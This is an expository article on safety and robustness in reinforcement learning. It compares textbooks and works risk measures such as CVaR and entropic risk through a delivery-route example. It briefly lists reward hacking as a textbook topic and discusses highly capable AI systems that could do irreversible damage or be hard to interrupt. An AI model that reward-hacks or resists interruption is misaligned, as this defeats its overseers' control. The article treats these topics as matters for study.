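# Safety and Robustness in Reinforcement Learning Textbooks

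## Reinforcement learning and the average it maximises

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical feedback. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists robotics, autonomous driving, power systems and healthcare among its uses, and more recently the fine-tuning of large language models. Nearly all of the textbook theory rests on one objective, finding the behaviour with the highest average total reward. Because an average can be high even when some outcomes are disastrous, some researchers who work on safety and robustness replace the average, some add conditions to it, and some ask how far to trust the model that produced it.

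### States, actions and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard introductory textbook, divide the problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then produces a reward r, a single number, and a next state s′. The probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) specify how likely each next state and reward are, given the current state and action. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if worn brakes make a van more likely to crash, the van's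 state must include brake wear.

One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, a high and a low battery, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and then someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. A flat battery matters only through this reward, which cancels out the reward from three cans, so the best policy allows any number of rescues if the robot collects enough cans to outweigh them.

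A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and their total is the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, explains that it keeps the sum finite when the task has no end and favours rewards that arrive sooner. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step. Discounting shrinks later losses too, so with γ = 0.95, a loss of 40 a hundred steps ahead counts as about 0.24 today.

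The return is random, because the environment is random and the policy may be too. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, meaning the average over all the ways the run could go. Sutton and Barto justify using this average with the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal.

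### Why planning works

Values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the best possible policy it reads

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads. Anyone who has the correct values can act optimally by looking one step ahead.

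The equation has exactly one solution, though this is not obvious because it defines values in terms of other values. To prove it, suppose two guesses at the values differ by at most d at any state, and substitute each into the right-hand side. For a given action, the rewards are the same and cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences between the guesses. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the results for that action differ by at most γd. Taking the best action cannot widen the gap, since the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between matching entries. The new values therefore also differ by at most γd.

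A mapping with this property is a contraction. The equation can have only one solution, because the update would leave any two solutions unchanged while also shrinking the gap between them, which is possible only if the gap is zero. A planner can approach this solution from any initial guess by applying the update repeatedly, a method called value iteration. Chen and colleagues show that after k rounds the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below one percent of its initial value, whatever the number of states.

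Textbooks maximise the average return partly for computational reasons. Petrik (2023), in the summer-school tutorial *Safe RL*, lists the properties of the average that let a planner break a long problem into single steps. The average of a total equals the average of its conditional averages, and a constant reward or a multiplying factor such as γ can move outside the average. Most risk measures, which are other ways of reducing a distribution of returns to one number, lack at least one of these properties.

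Exact planning is rarely possible, even when the goal is only to maximise the average return. It relies on three assumptions that Sutton and Barto say seldom hold in practice: we know the environment's probabilities accurately, we have enough computing power, and the state has the Markov property. Backgammon satisfies the first and third but not the second, because it has about 10²⁰ states and each round of value iteration has to visit all of them.

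### Learning from samples

When the probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn from experience. A model-based method uses the data to estimate the probabilities and then plans as if the estimates were exact. A model-free method learns values or a policy directly, without estimating the probabilities. The simplest version moves the value of a state, after each step, a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the current value of the next state. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods can reach the best possible accuracy for a given amount of data but need more memory and computation, while standard forms of Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, do not reach that accuracy in some regimes.

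Reinforcement learning methods also differ in whose actions they can learn from. On-policy methods need experience that the current policy generated. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that another policy chose, including those of human demonstrators. Offline learning is the extreme case, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions itself. These records may not cover all the actions the agent needs to compare. For example, if the recorded drivers always took the motorway, the data contain no information about the mountain road.

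### Two delivery routes

A delivery company has to choose between two routes. Route A returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −40, a crash, with probability 0.05. Route B always returns 7. As an MDP this has one state, two actions and a single step, so discounting plays no part. The values are

Route A: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−40) = 9.5 − 2 = 7.5

Route B: 7

An agent that maximises the standard objective picks route A, where it crashes one time in twenty. The calculation is correct, and a perfect planner with a perfect model would make the same choice.

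There is a reasonable case for this answer. Murphy notes that maximising expected reward is an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, and if −40 accurately expresses how bad a crash is, the principle favours route A. If a crash were worse than −50, it would favour route B. Repetition strengthens the case for route A. A single trip has a standard deviation of about 10.9, but over 10,000 independent trips the total is about 75,000, give or take about 1,100, against exactly 70,000 for route B. The company would almost certainly do better with route A, though it would also have about 500 crashes. This argument is good if crashes are independent, the company survives each of them, and profit on other trips can make up for them. It is much weaker for a patient or a farmer, who may get only one run.

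### Three questions in the word "safe"

People who call a policy safe may be answering any of three questions. One is how severe and how frequent the bad outcomes are when the model is exactly right. Petrik gives the example of a farm that uses reinforcement learning to decide how much pesticide to apply, with one run per year. He compares three policies that all average a profit of $1,000 a season. Profits cluster tightly under one policy and spread widely under the other two, a difference the mean doesn't show. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) base the theory in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* on the distribution of the return for this kind of reason.

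Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains when the model is known. In reinforcement learning, it comes from random rewards, random transitions and the policy's random choices (*Stochastic Actor-Critic*, 2026). More data does not reduce it. Even if the company knows that the crash rate on route A is 0.05, it cannot predict whether tomorrow's van will arrive.

The model may also be wrong. Suppose the company doesn't know the crash rate, but has driven route A twenty times and crashed once. Its estimate is again 0.05, and a planner that treats this estimate as exact again computes a value of 7.5. But a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about 0.001 to 0.25. Route A is worth 9.9 a trip at the low end and −2.4 at the high end. The two routes are equal at a crash rate of 0.06, so an error of just over 0.01 in the estimate is enough to reverse the decision.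 This uncertainty about the true model is called epistemic uncertainty, and more trips would reduce it.

For a one-off choice, the standard objective treats a known crash rate of 0.05 and a vague belief that averages 0.05 as equivalent. The mean of route A is 10 − 50 times the crash rate, which is 7.5 in both cases. Over many trips, bad luck tends to cancel out, but the error from a wrong estimate does not because, as Petrik points out, the model is unknown but does not change. If the true rate is 0.08, route A averages 6, and the company loses about 1 a trip compared with route B for as long as it keeps using route A. Robust MDPs address this by planning against a whole set of possible models.

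How many trips would settle the matter? Hoeffding's inequality, which Chen and colleagues apply to estimated transition probabilities, gives a bound. With probability above 1 − δ, an estimate from N independent samples is off by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2N ).

With δ = 0.05 and twenty trips, the error bound is 0.30, which is useless for estimating a rate near 0.05. Reducing it to 0.01, the distance between 0.05 and the break-even rate, takes about 18,400 trips. Bernstein's inequality lowers that number to roughly 4,700 because it accounts for the low variance of rare events.

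If the agent makes those 4,700 trips on route A while it is still learning, a true crash rate of 0.05 means about 235 crashes. Common exploration rules do not account for this harm. An ε-greedy agent chooses the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With two routes and ε = 0.1, an agent that has already concluded that route B is better still sends one van in twenty down route A. Safe exploration is the attempt to keep such harm acceptably unlikely during learning, and an agent can fail badly at this even if its final policy is flawless.

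### What a guarantee has to specify

Many methods in this field come with theorems, and a claim that a method "guarantees safety" means little until four things are clear.

The theorem bounds the learned policy's average return. Chen and colleagues judge algorithms mainly by how many samples they need before the learned policy's value is, with high probability, within some margin ε of the best achievable. Suppose ε = 0.1 in the two-route example. The best value is 7.5, and a policy that takes route A a fraction q of the time is worth 7 + 0.5q, so a policy within the margin must take route A on at least 80 percent of trips. Such a policy crashes, on average, at least once in every 25 trips. A good bound on the average can therefore require the behaviour that a safety engineer wants to rule out.

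Bounds also differ in the models they cover. A bound may hold only for the estimated model, for every model in some set around the estimate, or for every MDP of a given size. Chen and colleagues work mostly with finite tables of states and actions and assume that the learner knows the reward function in advance, although they say that assumption can often be relaxed.

In the Hoeffding calculation, δ = 0.05 means that at most one data set in twenty would give the company an estimate that is off by more than the stated error. The crash rate is also 0.05, but it is the chance of a crash on one trip. A policy described as "95 percent safe" could refer to either probability, and the difference matters to the driver because only the crash rate measures the risk of a trip.

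Finally, Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the distribution of interest. If the company recorded its trips only in summer, the 95 percent guarantee applies to the summer crash rate and doesn't cover January.

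## What the standard textbooks say about safety

The standard introductions to reinforcement learning mainly cover how to reach a high average return. They contain few guarantees about harm with clearly stated assumptions. Only one of the seven books in the table below has a chapter on safe methods.

Sutton and Barto's introduction and Murphy's overview are the broadest of the seven textbooks. *Algorithms of Reinforcement Learning* (Szepesvári, 2010) was written as a short book on the main algorithms and their theory. *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig) covers the whole of AI and gives reinforcement learning one of its 29 chapters. Cambridge University Press scheduled two mathematical textbooks for 2026. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations* (Mannor, Mansour and Tamar, 2026) develops planning and learning from first principles with complete proofs, and *Markov Decision Processes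 and Reinforcement Learning* (Puterman and Chan, 2026) is the successor to Puterman's 1994 textbook. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) concentrates on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent values or policies, and takes many examples from drones and communication networks.

| Book | Material closest to safety | Treatment of safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto | Built-in reflexes, reward design, safety as an open problem | No method developed |
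| Szepesvári | Exploration algorithms | None among the section titles or the 34 listed algorithms |
| Murphy | Reward hacking, a lower bound on policy improvement, distributional and offline learning | No section on risk-sensitive, constrained or robust methods |
| Russell and Norvig, fourth edition | A chapter on the philosophy, ethics and safety of AI | No section title in the reinforcement learning chapter mentions safety |
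| Mannor and colleagues | Linear programming, regret minimisation | No chapter on risk, constraints or robustness |
| Puterman and Chan | Partially observable models, an appendix on linear programming | No chapter on risk, constraints or robustness |
| Bista | Constraints, safety filters, evaluation | A full chapter |

For most of these books, the last column is based on titles, so it shows only which subjects have their own chapter or section. A section on exploration, for example, can include several pages on exploring safely without mentioning safety in its title.

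Some titles also sound more relevant to safety than they are. Murphy's section on offline learning includes "policy constraint methods", which limit how far a new policy may stray from the recorded actions, because the agent has little data about any others. These methods do not limit harm: if the delivery company's recorded drivers always took route A, a policy that stays close to the data will also take route A, whether or not that route is safe.

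The standard textbooks contain much of the mathematics behind safe methods. Murphy has a section on distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of the return and so makes it possible to calculate risk measures. Mannor and colleagues have a chapter on linear programming, a standard way to solve small MDPs with limits on cost. Murphy also gives a lower bound on policy improvement, which is a starting point for updates that should not make a policy worse. Bellemare and colleagues discuss decisions based on random returns, but a student could learn the other tools without seeing them used to judge a policy by anything other than its average return.

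The narrow scope is partly deliberate. Puterman and Chan explain in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier draft of their book, that they want to prepare readers for current research, not cover all of it. Mannor and colleagues wrote for an advanced undergraduate course. They almost certainly knew about work on safety, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) lists a 2013 paper led by Tamar, one of Mannor's coauthors, among the work on MDPs with uncertain parameters.

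Teaching the average first is reasonable because planning theory depends heavily on its properties. But readers may conclude that a large enough penalty ensures safety. Bista warns that even with a penalty of −100 for a collision, an agent may choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. The delivery company's penalty of −40 has the same problem.

The standard textbooks also discuss uncertainty about the environment, but often as a reason to explore. Sutton and Barto, Szepesvári and Murphy all include upper-confidence-bound methods, in which the agent picks the action whose value could plausibly be highest. After the company's twenty trips, an optimistic agent scores route A at 9.9, the top of the 95 percent interval, and takes it, whereas a robust planner scores it at −2.4, the bottom, and takes route B. Optimism makes sense when a mistake loses a little reward and teaches the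 agent something, but it is a poor rule when each mistake may wreck a van.

### Safety in Sutton and Barto's last chapter

Sutton and Barto discuss safety at the end of their book, in a chapter on topics they consider beyond its scope. Section 17.5 describes six open problems, the last of which is making it acceptably safe to put reinforcement learning agents into physical environments. Sutton and Barto call this one of the most pressing areas for future research.

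Section 17.6 gives their reasons in about three pages. In one sentence, they list hard and soft constraints, robust and risk-sensitive policies, and multiple objective functions as ways to reduce the risks of optimisation. They add that researchers have adapted some of these to reinforcement learning. But they don't explain the methods or cite a source for them, and the chapter's notes on further reading stop at Section 17.5.

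The textbooks also raise the problem of safe exploration, and treat a low probability of harm as a more realistic aim than no harm at all. Simulators help because an agent can crash in one without damaging anything. But a simulation is often too inaccurate to produce a policy that works safely in the real world, especially if the outcome depends on how people behave.

The nearest thing to a safety mechanism comes earlier in the chapter, in a discussion of what agents could usefully predict besides reward. An agent can learn to predict a particular event, and its designer can connect the prediction to a fixed response. Sutton and Barto compare this to blinking, since people learn to predict a poke in the eye but the blink is built in. A self-driving car could stop or turn away whenever its prediction of a collision passes some threshold. A robot vacuum cleaner could head for its charger as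 soon as it predicts any chance of running out of power, a reflex that the can-collecting robot lacks.

A reflex overrides the policy, so a high expected reward cannot outweigh it. How much it protects depends on the threshold and the quality of the prediction. If the delivery vans correctly predict a crash probability of 0.05 on route A, a threshold of 0.01 keeps them off the route, but with a threshold of 0.1 the reflex never triggers. An agent that learns to predict crashes only from its own trips must experience some crashes, or at least some near misses, before the reflex can protect it. Sutton and Barto present the idea as a design suggestion, without a guarantee.

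### The argument from control engineering

Sutton and Barto are cautiously optimistic about safety, and their reasons come mostly from control engineering, the discipline that designs automatic controllers for machines and industrial processes. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Reinforcement learning is a form of optimisation, so it has the familiar weakness of optimisation: a badly chosen objective can produce undesirable results.
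2. Engineers and architects have used optimisation for hundreds of years, mostly to good effect, and have developed ways to reduce its risks.
3. Harm during learning is not a new problem either. Control engineers have always had to deal with controllers whose behaviour could be catastrophic, for example in an aircraft or a delicate chemical process.
4. They have dealt with it through careful modelling, validation of the models and extensive testing. They also have a body of theory about adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to a system whose dynamics the engineers do not fully know.
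5. The hazards of reinforcement learning are therefore "not completely different" from hazards that people have managed successfully. Developers should follow the established practices, and researchers should adapt and extend the methods of control engineering.

The first step seems right. The second is also true, but it supports less than it appears to, because a constraint reduces risk only if someone has identified the harm to constrain. Sutton and Barto observe that agents sometimes violate considerations their designers never thought about, and they accept that keeping an agent's goals in line with our own remains a challenge. Control theory offers limited help here because it mostly takes the objective as given.

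Much of the argument rests on the fourth step, and I think this is where it is weakest.

Engineers can trust an aircraft's controller partly because they have good models of aircraft and can check those models. But Sutton and Barto's main reason for letting agents learn in the real world is that many environments, such as those in education, healthcare, transportation and public policy, are too hard to simulate accurately. A model too poor for simulation is usually also too poor to support a proof about the controller's behaviour. Adaptive control allows for unknown dynamics, but its theorems still need assumptions about the kind of unknowns involved.

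Some textbooks now combine control theory and reinforcement learning. Meyn's *Control Systems and Reinforcement Learning* begins with a "crash course" in control and covers stability before the Bellman equation. Roughly, a stable system returns to its target after a disturbance. Stability is valuable but differs from safety, since a van that swerves into oncoming traffic and then settles back into its lane is stable but not safe.

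Sutton and Barto caution that theoretical guarantees are never "iron-clad", because they depend on the assumptions behind the mathematics. For example, a proof that a van can always stop in time may assume a minimum grip on the road, in which case it doesn't apply on ice. They still consider the theory worthwhile, since automatic control would be less beneficial without it, but they say engineers need to combine it with practical risk management.

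A more basic objection is that the comparison fails for very capable AI systems. After a fault in a chemical plant, engineers can usually shut the plant down, find the cause and try again. If an AI system could do irreversible damage the first time it went wrong, its developers would need extremely high confidence that it was safe before switching it on. A formal guarantee would be hard to obtain because it would have to cover the system's goals as well as its stability. An observer cannot infer an agent's goals from its actions without knowing how rational the agent is, and the inference also depends on what outcomes the agent thinks are likely.

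This objection only slightly weakens the argument as it applies to vans or chemical plants. It is much stronger against using the record of control engineering to predict how safe far more capable systems will be. Sutton and Barto's conclusion is modest enough to allow for large differences, and they say that careful reward design is essential if people cannot vet an agent's actions or easily interrupt it.

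### Bista's chapter on safe reinforcement learning

Bista's chapter covers safety in much more detail than Sutton and Barto's single sentence. It opens with seven meanings of "safe", including an average cost that stays within a budget, a small probability of violating a limit, and a state that never leaves a safe set. These meanings can lead to different decisions. For example, route A just meets the limit if the delivery company allows an average of five crashes per hundred trips, but only route B is acceptable if a van must never crash.

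Most of the methods in the chapter fall into two groups. In the first, the agent maximises reward subject to separate limits on cost, usually by penalising cost and increasing the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit. In the second, a filter checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or changes any that look unsafe. Bista warns that an agent may exceed its cost limit while the penalty is still adjusting, and that a filter that relies on an incorrect model of the system may let a dangerous action through. Bista therefore recommends reporting the rate and severity of violations, and how often the filter intervened, alongside the reward.

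The chapter gives much less space to other subjects. Bista covers risk measures such as CVaR briefly and has no section on robust MDPs or on improving a baseline policy without risking worse performance. The selection partly reflects Bista's research on routing traffic in communication networks, which the chapter cites several times. The chapter is a good introduction to constraints and filters, but not a balanced survey of the field.

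Readers who want more have to turn to specialist works. Bista cites Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. Ou and Bi's *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) reviews how robust MDP models have developed, especially how researchers represent what the planner does not know.

### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández's survey gives an overview of safe reinforcement learning that the general textbooks lack. They define the field as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both. They divide the methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores.

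The first branch has four groups:

- **Worst-case criteria** judge a policy by its worst outcome or by the worst plausible model.
- **Risk-sensitive criteria** balance the return against a measure of risk, such as its variance, with a parameter that sets how much risk matters.
- **Constrained criteria** maximise the return while keeping other expected quantities within bounds.
- **Other criteria** come largely from financial engineering and include value at risk.

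In the second branch, the agent still maximises the expected return, but it explores more carefully. It may start from prior knowledge, learn from demonstrations or take advice from a teacher, who need not be an expert. Or it may use a measure of risk to decide which actions to try.

The division matters because careful exploration does not make the final policy cautious. In the two-route example, a company using the worst-case criterion chooses route B because its worst outcome is 7, compared with −40 for route A. A method from the second branch might help the agent learn about route A with fewer crashes, but it still maximizes the average, so it will choose route A once it has learned the true values.

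A cautious objective does not make exploration safe either. García and Fernández point out that their second category includes the first, because changing the objective also changes how the agent explores, but that change may not be enough. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that uses the worst-case criterion and prefers route B still sends one van in twenty down route A, so it will crash about once every 400 trips for as long as it keeps exploring.

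The classification has some minor flaws. The definition keeps the expected return as the goal, although many methods in the first branch replace it. The classification also has no separate group for methods that guarantee a new policy will be no worse than the current one.

A more important problem is that the worst-case group combines aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, although García and Fernández separate them within the group. The distinction can affect which route a planner chooses. The worst outcome of a trip on route A is −40, however much the company knows about the route. After twenty trips and one crash, the worst plausible average is −2.4. If the true crash rate is 0.05, more data will raise this worst plausible average towards 7.5, and a robust planner will eventually switch to route A, whereas a planner based only on the worst outcome never will.

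## Objectives that take account of bad outcomes

The delivery company can judge a route by its average return, which favours route A, or by its worst outcome, which rules out route A however rare crashes are. Most other risk measures, which also reduce the distribution of returns to one number, lie between these extremes. None of them requires better knowledge of the road, because the company already knows that the crash rate is exactly 0.05. It only has to decide how heavily to count a crash.

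### Variance and exponential utility

Investors have traded off the mean against the variance since Markowitz's work on portfolios in 1952, which *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends to MDPs. The simplest version subtracts a penalty:

score = mean − λ × variance

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance of route A is 0.95 × (10 − 7.5)² + 0.05 × (−40 − 7.5)² = 118.75, and that of route B is 0. With λ = 0.01, route A scores 6.3 and route B scores 7. The company switches to route B once λ exceeds about 0.004.

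A variance penalty penalises returns above the mean as well as returns below it. Suppose a third route returns 7 on nine trips in ten and 107 on the other. It is never worse than route B, and its mean is 17. But its variance is 900, so with λ = 0.02 it scores −1 and the company chooses route B instead.

Exponential utility avoids this problem. Howard and Matheson introduced it to MDPs in 1972, and the resulting objective now usually goes by the name of entropic risk:

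entropic risk = −(1/β) ln E[ e^(−βG) ]

G is the return and β > 0 is the risk parameter. The exponential gives low returns extra weight before averaging, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. With β = 0.01, route A scores 6.8, slightly below route B's 7. The two routes tie at β ≈ 0.0075. The score approaches the mean as β approaches 0 and the worst outcome as β grows. Route A scores −11.2 at β = 0.1 and −37.0 at β = 1.

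Few people have an intuition for what β should be, and the right value depends on the unit of reward. With β = 0.001, route A scores 7.4 and wins. If the company records the same rewards in a unit one tenth the size, making every figure ten times larger, and keeps the same β, route A scores 68 and route B scores 70, so route B wins.

### Quantiles and tail averages

Value at risk, or VaR, is a low quantile of the return. The 10 percent VaR of route A is 10, because only 5 percent of trips return less than that. Route B's is 7, so a company that maximises 10 percent VaR picks route A. It would still pick route A if a crash cost 40 million, because the return from a crash is below the quantile either way.

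At a level of 4 percent, the VaR of route A drops to −40. At exactly 5 percent, it depends on the definition used. It is −40 under the definition in Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, and 10 under the one in Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*.

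VaR is closely related to the probability of falling below a threshold. In an example from Marthe and colleagues, a farmer can ask for the chance that the harvest is under 2 tons, or for the VaR, which is the harvest the farmer can be 90 percent confident of reaching.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. On route A, the worst 10 percent consists of the 5 percent of trips that crash and another 5 percent that return 10, so the 10 percent CVaR is −15, against 7 for route B. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 how to compute it without first finding the quantile:

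CVaR = max over s of [ s − (1/α) E[ (s − G)⁺ ] ]

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so s acts as a target and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For route A with α = 0.1, a target of 0 gives 0 − 10 × 0.05 × 40 = −20, a target of 10 gives 10 − 10 × 0.05 × 50 = −15, and a target of 20 gives −105. The best target is the VaR, which is 10 here. The formula is useful for planning because fixing s leaves only an ordinary expectation.

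For continuous distributions, CVaR is the mean of all returns at or below the VaR. This shortcut is often used as the general definition, but when the return at the VaR has positive probability, the calculation must include only the part of that probability that falls within the tail. For route A, the shortcut gives 7.5, the mean of all returns, because every return is at or below 10.

CVaR is quite demanding in this example. Route A scores 10 − 2.5/α for any α of at least 5 percent, so route B scores higher at every α below 83 percent.

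### Coherent risk measures

In 1999 Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms for a sensible risk measure. For returns, where higher is better, they are:

1. **Monotonicity.** If one return is never lower than another, its score is not lower either.
2. **Translation.** Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the score.
3. **Scaling.** Multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
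4. **Pooling.** The score of a combined return is at least the sum of the separate scores.

A risk measure is called coherent if it satisfies all four conditions. The variance penalty violates monotonicity, as the third route shows. Entropic risk violates the scaling condition, so changing the units can reverse how it ranks two options.

Combining independent risks should improve the score, but VaR can make it worse. One van on route A has a 10 percent VaR of 10, so the separate scores of three vans add up to 30. The chance that at least one of three independent vans crashes is 14 percent, which is more than 10 percent, so the 10 percent VaR of their total is −20. With CVaR, the separate scores add up to −45 and the total scores about −24, so combining the vans improves the score.

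CVaR is coherent, and Hau and colleagues note that banking regulators have adopted coherent measures like it as a standard. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) is also coherent. It is the maximum over all β of the entropic risk minus ln(1/α)/β, and it never exceeds the CVaR at the same level. Every coherent measure equals a worst case over a set of probability models, which links coherent measures to robust MDPs.

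The axioms are useful checks, but a measure can fail one for a good reason. A small company might survive a loss of 40 and go bankrupt after a loss of 400. It could reasonably treat the larger loss as more than ten times as bad, even though this violates the scaling axiom.

| Objective | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.5 | 7 | A |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | 6.3 | 7 | B |
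| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 6.8 | 7 | B |
| 10 percent VaR | 10 | 7 | A |
| 10 percent CVaR | −15 | 7 | B |
| 10 percent EVaR | −34.3 | 7 | B |
| Worst outcome | −40 | 7 | B |

### A coin toss before the route

With a single decision, the company can compute whichever measure it prefers for each option and compare the results. Planning is harder when decisions follow one another. Suppose the company first receives 0 or 100 on a fair coin flip, then chooses a route. It wants to maximize the 50 percent CVaR of the total.

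Any total after a payment of 100 is at least 60, and any total after a payment of 0 is at most 10. The worst half of the outcomes is therefore the half in which the coin paid 0. Those outcomes average 7.5 if the company then takes route A and 7 if it takes route B, so the best plan is to take route A after a 0.

Now suppose the coin flip has returned 0, and the company recalculates the 50 percent CVaR. The worst half of trips on route A average 5, because one in ten of those trips ends in a crash, while route B still returns 7, so the company now prefers route B. It had already allowed for this outcome when it made its plan, yet it now wants to abandon that plan, a problem called time inconsistency.

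The two calculations differ because they count different outcomes. In the calculation made at the start, every outcome after a 0 belongs to the worst half, so the company should weigh these outcomes equally and compare their means. The fresh calculation, made after the 0, counts only the worst half of these outcomes.

Ordinary dynamic programming leads to the same mistake because it works backwards, fixing the best action at the last decision before moving to earlier ones. With 50 percent CVaR, it would fix route B after a 0 and produce a plan worth 7 instead of 7.5.

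An agent that maximises CVaR also gains nothing by doing better in runs that are already going well, unless its designer adds a second criterion to break ties. In the example, the choice of route has no effect on the score after a payment of 100. The company could even throw away 90 of the 100 and skip the trip, and the 50 percent CVaR would still be 7.5.

### Static and nested risk

A static risk measure applies once, to the total return from the start, whereas a nested one (also called dynamic or recursive) applies at every step, to the immediate reward plus the nested value of the next state. Ruszczyński developed the theory of nested measures for MDPs in 2010. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) uses a version of his definition for which the update is again a contraction, so value iteration works and some optimal policy depends only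 on the current state.

In the coin example, the routes score 5 and 7 in the last step of the nested calculation, so the company chooses route B, and the overall value is 7. The company never wants to change this policy, because it applies the same standard at each step, but the policy is slightly worse by the static measure.

Static and nested risk measures give different guarantees. A static 50 percent CVaR of 7.5 means that the worst half of complete runs averages 7.5, which the company could check against its records, but it does not guarantee that each later decision will look sensible by itself. A nested measure guarantees consistent decisions, but its value is not the tail average of anything the company can observe.

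The nested value can be too low. If the company takes route A after either payment, it is 5, although the static 50 percent CVaR is 7.5. The nested calculation averages the worst half of the worst half, which here equals the 25 percent CVaR. If this halving repeats for ten steps, the result can depend on about one run in a thousand.

The nested value can also be too high, which is more worrying for safety. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a van stays in the depot, for a return of 0, or drives route A. The nested 50 percent calculation scores route A at 5 and the depot at 0. The worse half is the depot, so the overall value is 0, which doesn't reflect the possible crash on route A. The worst half of actual outcomes includes some crashes and averages −2.

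If a single draw produced the same three returns with the same probabilities, the nested value would also be −2. A nested measure can therefore give different scores to two policies with the same distribution of returns, solely because their uncertainty is resolved at different times.

### What dynamic programming can optimise

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which static objectives ordinary dynamic programming can optimise exactly in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. To make the result as general as possible, they let the planner keep the whole distribution of returns for each state and action. Working backwards from the last step, the planner picks the action whose distribution scores best at each step.

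They proved that an objective must have two properties for this to work in every MDP. The first, independence, requires that if one gamble scores higher than another, it must not score lower when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third gamble. The second, translation, requires that adding the same amount to every outcome of both gambles must not reverse their order.

CVaR fails the independence condition, as the coin example shows. At the 50 percent level, CVaR ranks route B above route A, 7 to 5. If each route is mixed equally with the same large payment, CVaR ranks route A above route B, 7.5 to 7.

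By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an objective that satisfies independence and continuity must rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function. If it also has the translation property, that function must be linear or exponential. Entropic risk is therefore the only continuous objective, apart from the mean, that ordinary dynamic programming can optimise exactly, up to rescalings that leave the ranking unchanged. This argument doesn't cover VaR, which is not continuous, but VaR also fails independence.

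Entropic risk has its own Bellman equation. With known rewards and no discounting, it reads

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − (1/β) ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) e^(−βv(s′)) ].

This works because the exponential of a sum is a product, so money already collected becomes a common factor and cannot affect the next choice. In the coin example with β = 0.01, the company takes route B whether the coin paid 0 or 100.

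With discounting, a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, so the company should treat the risk attached to it with a parameter of βγᵗ. Suppose the company chooses between the two routes every day, with γ = 0.95 and β = 0.01. The parameter stays above the break-even value of 0.0075 for the first six days, so the best policy takes route B on those days and route A after that. This is odd for a safety objective, because the company permanently accepts more risk after the sixth day.

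A nested version of entropic risk applies the same β at every step, which removes this effect. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses this version to learn from recorded data, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how many samples an agent needs when it can query a simulator. Both can use a Bellman equation and a policy that does not change over time. But their guarantees apply to the nested value, which is not the entropic risk of the total return.

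### Adding the running total to the state

The theorem applies to policies that depend on the original state and the time. A planner can get around it by adding more information to the state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show the value of memory with a small example. An agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It can always finish with a total of exactly 1 if it remembers the first reward, but otherwise its total must vary.

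Bäuerle and Ott used this idea for CVaR in 2011. Their method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and goes roughly as follows:

1. Fix a target s for the total return.
2. Add to the state the amount still needed to reach the target. After a reward r, the remaining target changes from s to (s − r)/γ.
3. Find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall at the end. This is an ordinary MDP, so dynamic programming applies.
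4. Adjust s and repeat.

In the coin example with a target of 10, the company still needs 10 after a payment of 0. Route A has an expected shortfall of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and route B has a shortfall of 3, so the planner picks route A. After a payment of 100, no shortfall is possible. The formula gives 10 − 2 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 7.5, which is the correct static value.

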